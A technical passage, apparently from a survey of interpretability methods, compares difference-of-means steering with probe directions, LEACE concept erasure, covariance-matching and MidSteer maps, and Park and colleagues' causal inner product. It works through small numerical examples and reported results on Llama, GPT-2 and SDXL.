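Steering along the difference vector d doesn't require this assumption. EleutherAI's blog post *diff in means* claims that editing along d is worst-case optimal, and a guarantee of this kind has a short proof. Suppose a linear probe with weights u predicts the concept better than a constant does, under a convex loss that rewards high scores for texts with the concept and low scores for the others. By Jensen's inequality, the probe's average loss is at least what it would be if every text were replaced by its class mean. If u·d were zero or negative, the texts with the concept would have a mean score no higher than the others, and a constant between the two mean scores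 would do at least as well as the probe. So u·d > 0 for every such probe, and adding a positive multiple of d raises its score.

No other direction has this property. For example, a probe with weights (1, −1) detects A with an AUROC of 0.62, but steering along A's probe direction, (0.5, 1), lowers its score. If the later layers used such weights, steering would lower their reading of the concept. The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect on linear readouts of the concept and doesn't limit side effects. A researcher who knows which weights the later layers use can choose a more effective vector.

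### Tests of the two vectors

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) was an early attempt to make a language model answer more truthfully by editing the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. It considered both vectors as directions for the edit, the weights of a probe for truth and the vector from the mean activation on false statements to the mean on true ones. The step size is a multiple of the activations' standard deviation along the chosen direction, which keeps it in proportion to their normal variation.

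Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove a result in favor of the difference vector. They take pairs of matched activations, h₊ from a response that shows a behavior and h₋ from one that doesn't, and look for the single vector v that minimizes the average of

‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖².

The mean of the differences is the vector with the smallest average squared distance to them. The proof requires only that the distributions have finite means. The same vector minimizes the average squared distance under any other inner product, so whitening the activations first would not change it.

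The theorem's weak point is its objective, which assumes that a response will show the behavior if its activation lands close to the matched one. The objective also doesn't account for what the vector does to responses that already show it.

Im and Li then compared steering vectors on seven behaviors, including seeking wealth and accepting correction, in the 7B chat version of Llama 2. One vector was the difference vector, and another was the weight vector of a trained classifier, scaled to the standard deviation along it. They added both at layer 13 and chose each one's strength on separate validation questions. These are averages over the seven behaviors, calculated from their reported scores:

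| Measure | Difference vector | Classifier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the intended answer, multiple choice | 71.1% | 56.2% |
| Change in that probability where the model already favored the intended answer | −27.4 points | +7.6 points |
| Difference in rating between adding and subtracting the vector, open questions | 1.09 | 1.65 |

The difference vector did best on every behavior in the multiple-choice test. On open questions, where GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10, the difference vector did best on four of the seven behaviors. The classifier had a higher average there, mostly because of one behavior, accepting correction, where it scored 7.58 and the difference vector scored 2.28.

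The comparison is weaker evidence about direction than it appears. In Im and Li's plot for one behavior, the two vectors point in similar directions but the classifier's is much shorter, and the largest multiplier they tried was 3. They also trained the classifier by gradient descent. From zero weights, the first step points along d when the classes are equal in size, and only later steps depend on the covariance, so a short training run can end close to the difference vector.

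Adding any fixed vector can push activations too far, as the second row of the table shows. An activation already at the mean for the behavior ends up at that mean plus d, beyond where such activations usually lie. The shorter classifier vector overshot less.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) avoids choosing a steering strength. It scales the probe's weights to unit length and reflects the activation across the mean along that direction, so the size of the edit depends on how far the activation is from the mean in that direction. The difference of means affected the model's output most, though the effects were fairly small in the middle layers. This test has its own bias, because a reflection moves activations further along directions where they vary more, and whitening gives those directions less weight in the probe.

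*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses a stricter test with a known target. It takes one prompt about someone born in the 1920s and another about someone born in the 1980s, and replaces the first activation's component along a candidate direction with the second's. If the model uses that direction for birth year, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s. The paper argues that probes trained without regularization (a penalty on large weights) favor directions that fail under such interventions. This fits the variance example above, since regularization limits the weight on directions that hardly vary.

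Steering benchmarks mostly support the same conclusion. On AxBench, which Wu and colleagues ran with Gemma-2-2B and 9B, prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. Methods such as the difference of means were best at detecting concepts. In theory, the covariance should help with detection, so this result suggests that Σ⁻¹d can lose its advantage when researchers have to estimate it. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* cites AxBench as evidence that the difference of means is a strong baseline for steering too.

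However, rankings on AxBench can change with the setup. Wu and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features, were not competitive, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines. In image models, *SwordBench* (2026) reports that trained probes such as logistic regression separate concepts in real photographs, including faces and medical images, better than directions computed from statistics do, though neither kind steered perfectly.

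### Erasing a concept with LEACE

Adding a vector treats every activation alike, whereas removing a concept requires an estimate of how much of it each activation contains. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, look for the affine map that hides a concept from linear classifiers while changing the activations as little as possible. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, has three steps for an activation x:

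1. Subtract the mean μ of all the activations and whiten the result with their total covariance, which gives Σ^(−½)(x − μ).
2. Find the component along the whitened cross-covariance between the activations and the concept's label. For a yes-or-no concept, the cross-covariance is π(1 − π)d, where π is the share of texts with the concept, so this is the component along Σ^(−½)d.
3. Multiply the component by Σ^½ to undo the whitening, and subtract it from x.

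For a yes-or-no concept, the three steps reduce to

r(x) = x − [ d·Σ⁻¹(x − μ) / (d·Σ⁻¹d) ] d.

The number in brackets is the score of the best linear probe, centered and rescaled. LEACE therefore uses the probe direction to measure the concept and the difference vector to remove it.

After the edit, both classes have the same mean. Belrose and colleagues prove that equal class means are necessary and sufficient for linear guardedness, which means that under any convex loss, no linear classifier does better than a constant prediction. Sufficiency follows from Jensen's inequality. A linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if every text were at its class mean, and if the class means are equal, the classifier would then make the same prediction for every text.

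The guarantee doesn't cover every measure of performance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC, which depends only on rankings, even when the two means are equal. Suppose all texts without the concept score 0, while a quarter of those with it score 3 and the rest score −1. Both means are 0, but a text with the concept has the lower score three times out of four. Nonlinear classifiers may also recover the concept.

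Many affine maps make the class means equal, since they only have to send d to zero. An orthogonal projection does so by measuring the concept with d instead of Σ⁻¹d. In the two-dimensional example, if half the texts show A, with mean (12, 1), and the other half have mean (10, 0), the average squared change is 3.75 for LEACE and 4.65 for the orthogonal projection. The projection's change is larger because it also depends on irrelevant variation along the first coordinate. Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE makes the smallest average squared change under every inner product, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one here.

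She does have to project about the mean activation, which is (11, 0.5) in this example and which LEACE leaves in place. Projecting about zero would subtract three times the difference vector from the mean, moving it to (5, −2.5). The classes would still have equal means, but the average squared change would rise from 3.75 to 48.75. In general, moving the mean adds the squared length of the move to the average squared change without hiding the concept any better. When activations have a large offset, this addition can be most of the total.

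Belrose and colleagues showed the practical value of these adjustments in an experiment that erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of several language models. They fitted the maps one layer at a time because an edit changes the activations in all later layers. They compared LEACE with SAL, an older method that also equalizes the class means but doesn't correct for the mean or for correlations between features. Prediction loss in Meta's LLaMA 7B, in bits per byte of text, rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Predicting tokens from their frequency alone gives a loss of 2.90. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

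SAL and LEACE both hide parts of speech from linear classifiers, so the extra loss under SAL probably comes from damage to other information. But the two methods differ in both the origin and the inner product, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

Erasing a concept doesn't require the covariance if the researcher already knows whether a text has the concept. EleutherAI's follow-up post *oracle leace* derives the best erasure for this case, x − (z − π)d, where the label z is 1 or 0. LEACE thus uses the covariance to infer the label from the activation.

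### Matching the mean and the covariance

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, derive maps that make activations from a source class resemble those of a target class. Their first map minimizes the average squared change while giving the steered source class the same mean as the target class. The solution adds the difference between the class means to each source activation, which gives ordinary steering a second justification.

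Their second map must also match the covariances. If μ_s and Σ_s are the mean and covariance of the source class, and μ_t and Σ_t those of the target, it sends x to

μ_t + W(x − μ_s), with W = Σ_s^(−½) (Σ_s^½ Σ_t Σ_s^½)^½ Σ_s^(−½).

When the coordinates vary independently in both classes, W multiplies each coordinate by the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. When the covariances are equal, W is the identity and the map again adds the difference vector. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes difference-of-means steering as implicitly assuming equal covariances.

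If the assumption fails, adding d can leave activations outside the target's usual range. Suppose both classes are Gaussian, with a standard deviation along some direction of 2 in the source class and 1 in the target class. After adding d, about 32% of source activations lie more than two target standard deviations from the target mean along that direction, compared with about 5% of target activations.

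Singh and colleagues tested both maps on short biographies. They steered the final activations for men's biographies towards women's, trained a classifier to predict each person's profession, and measured the gap in its accuracy between men and women in the same profession. In a separate test, they steered GPT-2 large away from toxic text during generation. Perplexity measures how unlikely the resulting text is under a larger model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

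| Measure (lower is better) | No steering | Difference vector | Mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, BERT | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| Gender gap, GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Gender gap, Llama-2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |
| Share of toxic continuations, GPT-2 large | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Perplexity, GPT-2 large | 24.7 | 28.0 | 30.7 |

Matching the covariance reduced the gender gap in all three models, and profession accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points from its unsteered level. In a similar test with English dialects, the two maps did about equally well. The toxicity result is harder to interpret because the full map also raised perplexity more than adding d did. Singh and colleagues applied each map at only one strength, so a larger multiple of d might have given the same trade-off between toxicity and perplexity.

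Both maps apply only to activations from the source class, so those activations must first be identified. For gender, Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network that was right 96.8% of the time. During text generation, they steered only the activations closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one, which worked better than using a classifier. Steering only the selected activations avoids pushing those that already have the target concept further out, the problem that Im and Li found with difference vectors.

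### Switching one concept for another

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) builds the selection into the map itself. It shows that the usual way of erasing a concept, x − (x·s)s for a unit-length steering vector s, is a special case of LEACE. This formula is optimal if the activations have mean zero and identity covariance, which real activations rarely do. Doubling the subtracted term reflects the activation and replaces the concept with its opposite. LEACE-Switch is the LEACE version of this reflection, and it accounts for the mean and covariance.

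A reflection works in both directions, however. If it turns horses into motorcycles, it also turns motorcycles into horses. MidSteer instead minimizes the average squared change subject to a one-way condition: after the edit, the covariance of the activations with the source concept's label must equal their original covariance with the target concept's label. Write c₁ and c₂ for the covariances of the original activations with the two labels. Each is the concept's shift from the overall mean, multiplied by the share of texts that show the concept. For one pair of concepts, the solution is

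x + [ c₁·Σ⁻¹(x − μ) / (c₁·Σ⁻¹c₁) ] (c₂ − c₁).

This map, like LEACE, measures the source concept with the inverse covariance and makes the change along a difference of means. It is the same as LEACE when c₂ is zero.

The two-dimensional example shows what the covariance contributes. Suppose A and B are equally rare in a corpus with mean (10, 0) and covariance diag(4, 1), so their shifts are (2, 1) and (2, −1). To turn A into B, MidSteer adds a multiple of (0, −2) to each activation. At A's mean the multiple is 1, which moves the activation to B's mean. At B's mean it is 0, because the shifts are orthogonal after whitening. With the Euclidean inner product, the multiple at B's mean would be 0.6, which would move the activation from (12, −1) to (12, −2.2), although it needed no change.

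Gaintseva and colleagues tested switching horses to motorcycles in SDXL, an image generator. They used CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to score how well the images matched each concept. MidSteer, LEACE-Switch and the plain reflection turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. On prompts that already asked for a motorcycle, the motorcycle score stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer but fell to 52.9 with the plain reflection and 53.3 with LEACE-Switch. MidSteer's advantage on these prompts comes from the one-way condition, since LEACE-Switch also uses the covariance.

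The plain reflection and LEACE-Switch differ only in LEACE-Switch's adjustments for the mean and covariance, so comparing them on unrelated images shows the effect of those adjustments. For pictures of cows, the distance from the unsteered images (FID) was 42.7 with the plain reflection and 25.2 with LEACE-Switch. Pictures of pigs and dogs also changed less with LEACE-Switch, but those of legislators changed slightly more.

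One experiment tested switching toxicity to helpfulness in the 7B chat version of Llama 2. At the highest strength in the main comparison, MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, while the plain reflection gave 0.380 and LEACE-Switch gave 0.346. The plain reflection also reduced the score for four unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11, while MidSteer left it almost unchanged at 8.48. That strength was five times the one for which MidSteer is provably optimal, so the theorem alone doesn't explain this result.

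### What the covariance costs

MidSteer adds no computation during generation, because a researcher can merge the map into the model's weights. But estimating the map takes far more data than estimating a difference vector. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 samples for the covariance of the activations and 1,000 for the covariance with each concept. Singh and colleagues' second map needs a full, invertible covariance matrix for each class. For Llama-2, they first reduced the activations to 768 dimensions.

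Estimation errors matter most when a researcher steers along the probe direction. Even with an exact covariance, the sampling error can be longer than the true difference vector in whitened coordinates, as in the earlier calculation for 250 texts per class. Converting the whitened difference to a probe direction multiplies it by Σ^(−½), which magnifies the errors along low-variance directions, and steering then adds those errors to the activations.

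LEACE is less exposed, because the covariance affects only the size of each edit and its direction remains d. Any map of the form

x − [ u·(x − μ) / (u·d) ] d

sends d to zero, whatever the measuring vector u, as long as u·d is not zero. A poor estimate of Σ⁻¹d therefore makes the edit larger than necessary but still equalizes the class means. An error in d does weaken the erasure on new texts, since part of the true difference remains. With few texts, a researcher can use a regularized probe direction, (Σ + λI)⁻¹d, as u. Raising λ turns LEACE gradually into an orthogonal projection about the mean, which needs no covariance.

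## The causal inner product from the unembedding matrix

LEACE and similar maps use a covariance of activations, which researchers have to estimate from a lot of text. At the last layer, researchers can also compute a covariance from the model's weights alone, the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary, Cov(γ). Park and colleagues use its inverse to define an inner product for concepts.

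Their argument has three premises: training doesn't determine angles at the last layer, concepts that can vary independently should be orthogonal, and such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. The third premise makes it possible to calculate the inner product.

### Concepts as pairs of tokens

Park and colleagues define a concept as any factor that can change while everything else about the text stays the same. They consider concepts with two values and write them with an arrow, such as male⇒female. Changing only the concept's value turns one possible next token into another, for example "king" into "queen". They assume that the concept's value can be read from each token, so a set of such counterfactual pairs specifies the concept.

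Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values defines an output. For example, male⇒female and English⇒French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, since no word can be both French and Russian.

By this definition English⇒French and German⇒Spanish aren't separable either, because no word has a value for both. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use a looser definition in *When Language Representations Interact*, which requires only that changing one concept not affect the distribution of the other. They count Italian⇒Portuguese as separable from contrasts between other related languages.

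A vocabulary of four tokens in two dimensions is enough to follow the rest of the argument. Let the unembedding vectors be

king = (0, 0), queen = (2, 0), roi = (1, 1), reine = (3, 1).

Changing male to female adds (2, 0) in both languages, and changing English to French adds (1, 1) for both genders.

### One vector to measure, another to intervene

If the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(actress) − γ(actor) and so on are all positive multiples of one vector γ_W, Park and colleagues call γ_W the unembedding representation of the concept W. It measures the concept. For a final activation h and any counterfactual pair,

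log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α h·γ_W,

where α > 0 depends on the pair but not on the context. A single direction therefore predicts the log odds of every pair. An ordinary trained probe could give a different direction. For example, if French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could put weight on gender, but γ_W would not, because its pairs differ only in language.

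The vector that changes a concept W comes from pairs of contexts. If W is gender, one pair is "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Ideally, the two final activations, h₀ and h₁, give different probabilities for W but the same probabilities for every concept separable from it. If h₁ − h₀ is a positive multiple of one vector λ_W for all such pairs, λ_W is the embedding representation of W. It has this name because Park and colleagues call the final activation the context embedding.

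For a concept Z that is separable from W, the log odds between two tokens that differ only in Z are α h·γ_Z. They must be the same for h₀ and h₁, while the log odds for W must rise. This gives two conditions:

λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0.

Adding cλ_W to a final activation therefore changes the log odds for W by αc λ_W·γ_W, which grows with c, and leaves the log odds for Z unchanged.

In the four-token vocabulary, (2, −2) meets both conditions for gender, since its inner product is 4 with (2, 0) and 0 with (1, 1). Adding it raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 4 and doesn't change the log odds of "roi" over "king". Adding the measuring vector (2, 0) instead has the same effect on "queen" over "king", but it also raises the log odds of "roi" over "king" by 2, making the model more likely to write French.

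Probing and steering by activation covariance also required two vectors, for a general reason. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that if a fixed rule for converting probe directions into steering vectors agrees with every invertible change of coordinates, it must send them all to zero. Converting one into the other requires an inner product, which is easy to overlook because software stores both as lists of numbers of the same length.

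### Training does not fix the angles

As derived earlier, the next-token probabilities do not change under γ(y) → Aγ(y) + β and h → A⁻ᵀh. To see the effect on angles, replace each unembedding vector (x, y) in the example by (x − ky, y), and each activation (h₁, h₂) by (h₁, kh₁ + h₂). Every token keeps its score, because

(x − ky)h₁ + y(kh₁ + h₂) = xh₁ + yh₂.

| k | Male⇒female | English⇒French | Angle |
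|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 45° |
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (−1, 1) | 135° |

Three models with these vectors would give the same probabilities in every context, so the training objective has the same value for all three angles.

The transformation does preserve parallel lines, so if the differences for male⇒female all point the same way in one version, they do so in every version. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a related "all-or-none" theorem that, under specific conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. The outputs can therefore determine whether a concept has a direction without determining the angle between that direction and another concept's.

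A real network can't produce every version exactly, because the final normalization restricts the activations it can output, but ordinary models allow some of them. Llama models, for example, multiply each coordinate by a learned factor just before the unembedding. Doubling one of these factors and halving the matching coordinate of every unembedding vector changes the angles but leaves the outputs unchanged. Yao and colleagues argue that a quantity that changes under such a transformation is a property of the model's parameters, not of the function it computes.

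Yao and colleagues accept that training returns one particular set of parameters, whose angles are facts about the model we have. They add that a researcher who wants to claim anything more general has to show that the angles are stable across random seeds and training runs.

Gradient descent may also make some angles more likely than others, even though the objective is the same for all of them. Its steps depend on Euclidean length, so the three versions in the table would follow different paths in further training. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) studies this in a simplified model where contexts and tokens both express a set of hidden binary concepts. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues hold the activations fixed and train only the unembedding vectors with an exponential loss. Gradient descent then makes all the unembedding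 differences for one concept converge to the single direction that separates the activations with the widest margin. They also argue that gradient descent can make independent concepts almost orthogonal in the Euclidean sense.

In Park and colleagues' experiments, most separable concepts in Llama-2 7B were already nearly orthogonal under the Euclidean inner product, but in Gemma-2B the Euclidean angles did not follow the concepts' meanings. Gemma uses the same vectors to embed and unembed tokens, which Park and colleagues suggest may make the origin of their space meaningful. So the first premise holds for the objective, but it doesn't show that Euclidean angles in a trained model are arbitrary.

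### Orthogonality as a requirement

A causal inner product is an inner product u·Mv for which γ_W·Mγ_Z = 0 whenever W and Z are causally separable. Park and colleagues impose this as a requirement because it seems a natural way to represent concepts that vary freely. It also converts measuring vectors into steering vectors. The vector Mγ_W satisfies

(Mγ_W)·γ_W > 0 and (Mγ_W)·γ_Z = 0,

which are the two conditions on λ_W. They determine λ_W up to its length if enough concepts are separable from W. In Llama-2 7B, whose final activations have 4,096 coordinates, this takes 4,095 other concepts whose directions, together with γ_W, span the space.

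An inner product that makes concept directions orthogonal is easy to find when there are few concepts. If the columns of a d × d matrix G are the linearly independent directions of d concepts, then M = (GGᵀ)⁻¹ makes them all orthogonal, however small the original angles between them were. We therefore learn nothing about the model from the existence of such an inner product in this case.

The requirement can't be met exactly for more than d mutually separable concepts, because a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions. Language models may well store more features than they have dimensions, and Garg and colleagues analyze this case. Their condition on probes corresponds to λ_W·γ_Z ≈ 0 in Park and colleagues' notation, and it doesn't involve an inner product on either space.

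Steering without side effects therefore doesn't strictly require the second premise. In the four-token vocabulary, (2, −2) is the only direction that is orthogonal to (1, 1) and raises the gender score, so we can find it without choosing an inner product. In a real model we would need the directions of thousands of other concepts, and the inner product lets us avoid collecting them.

### From the vocabulary to a formula

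To calculate M, Park and colleagues assume that knowing one concept's value for a randomly chosen word gives little information about the value of a separable concept. For example, knowing that a word is French doesn't help much in predicting whether it refers to a man or a woman. Formally, they assume that λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are independent for separable concepts W and Z, where γ is the unembedding vector of a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. The proof only needs the two products to be uncorrelated.

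Let the columns of G be the directions γ₁, …, γ_d of d mutually separable concepts, each with length 1 under M. Orthogonality and unit length together mean that GᵀMG = I, so

M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.

The embedding representation of concept i is λᵢ = Mγᵢ. The assumption about the vocabulary then says that, for two different concepts i and j,

0 = Cov(λᵢ·γ, λⱼ·γ) = γᵢ·M Cov(γ) Mγⱼ.

The matrix GᵀM Cov(γ) MG is therefore diagonal, and we can call it D⁻¹. Because GᵀM = G⁻¹, this says that G⁻¹ Cov(γ) G⁻ᵀ = D⁻¹, and inverting both sides gives

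GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D.

Park and colleagues choose D = I, which makes M equal to Cov(γ)⁻¹. The inner product is then u·Cov(γ)⁻¹v, and the steering vector for a concept is

λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W.

In the four-token vocabulary, the mean unembedding vector is (1.5, 0.5), the variances are 1.25 and 0.25, and the covariance between the coordinates is 0.25. The inverse covariance matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). Multiplying it by the gender direction (2, 0) gives (2, −2), the vector that changed gender without changing the language.

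The formula also solves the problem that training doesn't determine Euclidean angles. If γ becomes Aγ + β, Cov(γ) becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the factors of A cancel in the inner product. The causal angle between gender and language is therefore the same, 90°, in all three rows of the earlier table. However, an inner product based on a frequency-weighted covariance of the same vectors would be equally stable, so stability is a reason to reject the Euclidean inner product but not to prefer this one over other stable ones.

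### The mean unembedding vector

Concept directions are differences between tokens' unembedding vectors, so adding the same vector to every unembedding vector doesn't change them. Computing the covariance, however, requires subtracting the mean. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) writes out the calculation, which subtracts the mean unembedding vector from every row of the matrix before multiplying the matrix by its own transpose. Without the subtraction, the result is the covariance plus a term from the mean. In the four-token vocabulary, this extra term changes the 90° angle to 120°.

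Training doesn't fix the mean, so the error could take other values too. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a choice of origin in its transformation of the unembedding vectors and notes that this choice doesn't affect the model's probabilities. Subtracting the vocabulary mean is a convention that makes the result independent of the origin. It resembles centering activations on a corpus mean, with the vocabulary as the corpus and each token counted once.

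The mean matters directly when researchers study single tokens instead of pairs. Marinov and colleagues compare the positions of tokens from several languages, so they compute Cov(γ)^(−½)(γ(y) − E[γ]). Subtracting E[γ] makes tokens unrelated to a concept project to about zero on that concept's direction.

### The free choice of D

Requiring d concepts to be orthogonal imposes d(d − 1)/2 constraints on M, which has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. The remaining d degrees of freedom, 4,096 in Llama-2 7B, are the diagonal entries of D. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these values.

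The entries of D set the scale for each concept. For concept i, 1/Dᵢᵢ is the variance of λᵢ·γ over the vocabulary, so setting D = I makes one standard deviation over the vocabulary the unit of length for every concept. If D had unequal diagonal entries, the unit would differ between concepts.

If the other premises hold, the choice of D doesn't affect whether the d concepts are orthogonal, and it changes only the lengths of their steering vectors. It does affect angles with any other concept. For example, if two separable concepts lie along the axes in whitened coordinates and a third points along (1, 1), the third is at 45° to the first when D = I. Doubling the length of the first axis reduces the angle to 27°, and halving it increases the angle to 63°. English⇒French and French⇒German share a language, so they can't both be among the d mutually separable concepts, and their causal cosine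 is partly a result of setting D = I.

### Directions and probes in Llama-2 7B

Park and colleagues tested the framework on Llama-2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They considered 27 concepts, including verb endings, plurals, capitalization, male⇒female, country⇒capital and four pairs of languages. Each concept had between 4 and 63 pairs of single tokens, and they averaged the differences within these pairs to estimate γ_W.

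*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* tests whether a concept's counterfactual pairs share a direction. It leaves out one pair at a time, estimates the concept's direction γ_W from the rest, and projects the omitted pair's difference onto it. It compares the results with the differences between the words in 100,000 random pairs. The counterfactual pairs aligned with their concept's direction much better than random pairs did for every concept except thing⇒part, which includes pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

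This is good evidence that the first words of the pairs differ consistently from the second words, but weaker evidence about the relation within each pair. The average of the differences equals the average of the second words minus the average of the first, so the pairing doesn't affect it. Swapping the colors paired with "ant" and another thing, for example, would give the same thing⇒color direction. That direction may mostly separate color words from nouns. Parts of things are also things, which may be why thing⇒part failed.

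To test probing, Park and colleagues took 218 French and 214 Spanish passages of varying length from Wikipedia, each ending just before a word with a single-token translation in the other language, such as "musique" and "música". The score γ_W·h for French⇒Spanish was mostly negative for the French passages and positive for the Spanish ones, as predicted. The male⇒female direction did not separate the two languages.

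The direction came only from vocabulary pairs, so it transferred from words to the contexts in the Wikipedia passages. But language is easy to detect just before the model predicts a word, since the model has to put most of its probability on words of the right language. The test also doesn't help in choosing an inner product, because the score γ_W·h is the same dot product the model uses to score tokens, and the causal inner product only sets the length of γ_W.

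Marinov and colleagues repeated these tests on Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. They used 28 pairs from eight Germanic and Romance languages, plus three other concepts. In Qwen3-4B, male⇒female separated cleanly from random word pairs, most language pairs separated partially, and closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish separated more weakly. Directions for French and Spanish separated French from Spanish contexts, but so did an Italian⇒Portuguese direction. A language direction can therefore pick up what related languages have in common as well as the two languages that defined it.

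### Steering from "king" to "queen"

Park and colleagues tested steering with the vector λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W. They took 15 prompts written by GPT-4 for which Llama-2's most probable next word was "king", such as "Long live the" and "The lion is the". They added αλ_W to the final activation, with α from 0 to 0.4, and measured the log odds of "queen" over "king" and of "King" over "king".

Adding the vector for male⇒female raised the first and left the second almost unchanged. The vector for capitalization did the reverse, and the one for French⇒Spanish barely changed either. For the prompt "Long live the", "king" was the most probable next word at α = 0. At 0.1, "Queen" overtook it, and at 0.2, "king" fell to fifth. At 0.3 and 0.4, the top five were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". For the prompt "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "queen" only reached second, behind "woman".

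The 15 prompts add less evidence than they seem to. At the last layer, adding αλ_W changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by exactly

α λ_W·(γ(queen) − γ(king)),

whatever the prompt. The lack of an effect on "King" means that the male⇒female direction is nearly orthogonal to this pair under the causal inner product. The heatmap of causal inner products between the 27 concepts measures the same thing, and Lee and colleagues point out that even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. The rankings of whole words do depend on the prompt, and they show that the vector raises other female words too.

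Steering seems to have a smaller effect on longer texts. Marinov and colleagues found that it shifted the log odds steadily in the expected direction in their three models, but gave limited control over the generated text. The results depended heavily on the context and on how the tokenizer split the words.

### Which tokens to count

The third premise depends on giving every token equal weight. Park and colleagues chose equal weights because separable concepts can be correlated in ordinary text for reasons unrelated to the language itself. They checked the assumption by plotting λ_W·γ against λ_Z·γ for all 32,000 tokens. The two were uncorrelated for male⇒female and English⇒French, and correlated for two verb concepts that aren't separable.

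However, this isn't an independent check. With λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, the covariance of the two quantities is

γ_W·Cov(γ)⁻¹ Cov(γ) Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z = γ_W·Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z,

which is the causal inner product itself. The correlation therefore always equals the causal cosine, and the plot repeats the result that the two directions are nearly orthogonal.

The four-token vocabulary shows how much the weighting can matter. Suppose the four words occur in text with these frequencies:

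| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king, 50% | queen, 20% |
| French | roi, 10% | reine, 20% |

French words are then more often female, with a correlation of 0.36. Weighting the covariance by these frequencies gives gender and language a cosine of −0.36, or an angle of 111°. The resulting steering vector for gender also affects language. For each unit it adds to the log odds of "queen" over "king", it subtracts 0.38 from the log odds of "roi" over "king".

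Equal weights are right in this example only because the vocabulary contains all four words. If the tokenizer split "reine" into pieces, as Llama-2's splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", equal weights on the remaining three words would give the female and French directions a cosine of 0.5. Steering towards female would then raise the log odds of French by half as much as those of female. Tokenizers tend to give common words their own tokens, so word frequency affects which words are in the vocabulary even when every token has equal weight. Most tokens in a real vocabulary have nothing to do with gender, so these distortions are probably much smaller, but the assumption doesn't guarantee that they disappear.

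A third possibility is to weight each token by the probability that the model currently gives it. This follows from later work by the same three researchers with Todd Nief. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, measure the distance between two final activations by the KL divergence between their next-token distributions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For a small change δ in h, this divergence is approximately

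½ δ·Cov_h(γ)δ,

where Cov_h(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors when the tokens have their current probabilities. It equals the unweighted Cov(γ) when h = 0 and every token is equally likely, which is far from any useful prediction. In other contexts the covariance is different, so no single inner product gives the right distances everywhere.

Park, Nief and colleagues describe adding a probe's weights directly to an activation as a type mismatch. Their alternative, dual steering, moves the average unembedding vector under the model's prediction, E[γ | h], along the probe's weights β_W, and then finds the activation that gives this average. For a small step t, the activation changes by approximately

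t Cov_h(γ)⁻¹β_W.

This is the formula for λ_W with the current probabilities in place of equal weights. They prove that, among all activations with a given probe score, dual steering finds the one whose predictions differ least from the original. If the predictions also factorize into the concept and everything else, dual steering preserves everything else as well as possible. For example, factorizing means that the ratio of the probabilities of "mother" and "father" is the same as the ratio for "sister" and "brother". The independence assumption applies to the model's predictions in one context instead of to its vocabulary.

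In one example, they steered Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs after "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Adding the probe's weights moved much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". The comparison supports converting a probe direction before using it for steering. It doesn't show whether weighting the covariance by the current probabilities works better than weighting it equally, because adding the probe's weights used no covariance.

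### Concepts without a token pair

The framework covers only concepts that changing one token can express. Nguyen and Leng point out that truthfulness isn't one of them. "The earth is flat" is false, but no single token makes it false, and no list of token pairs turns false statements into true ones.

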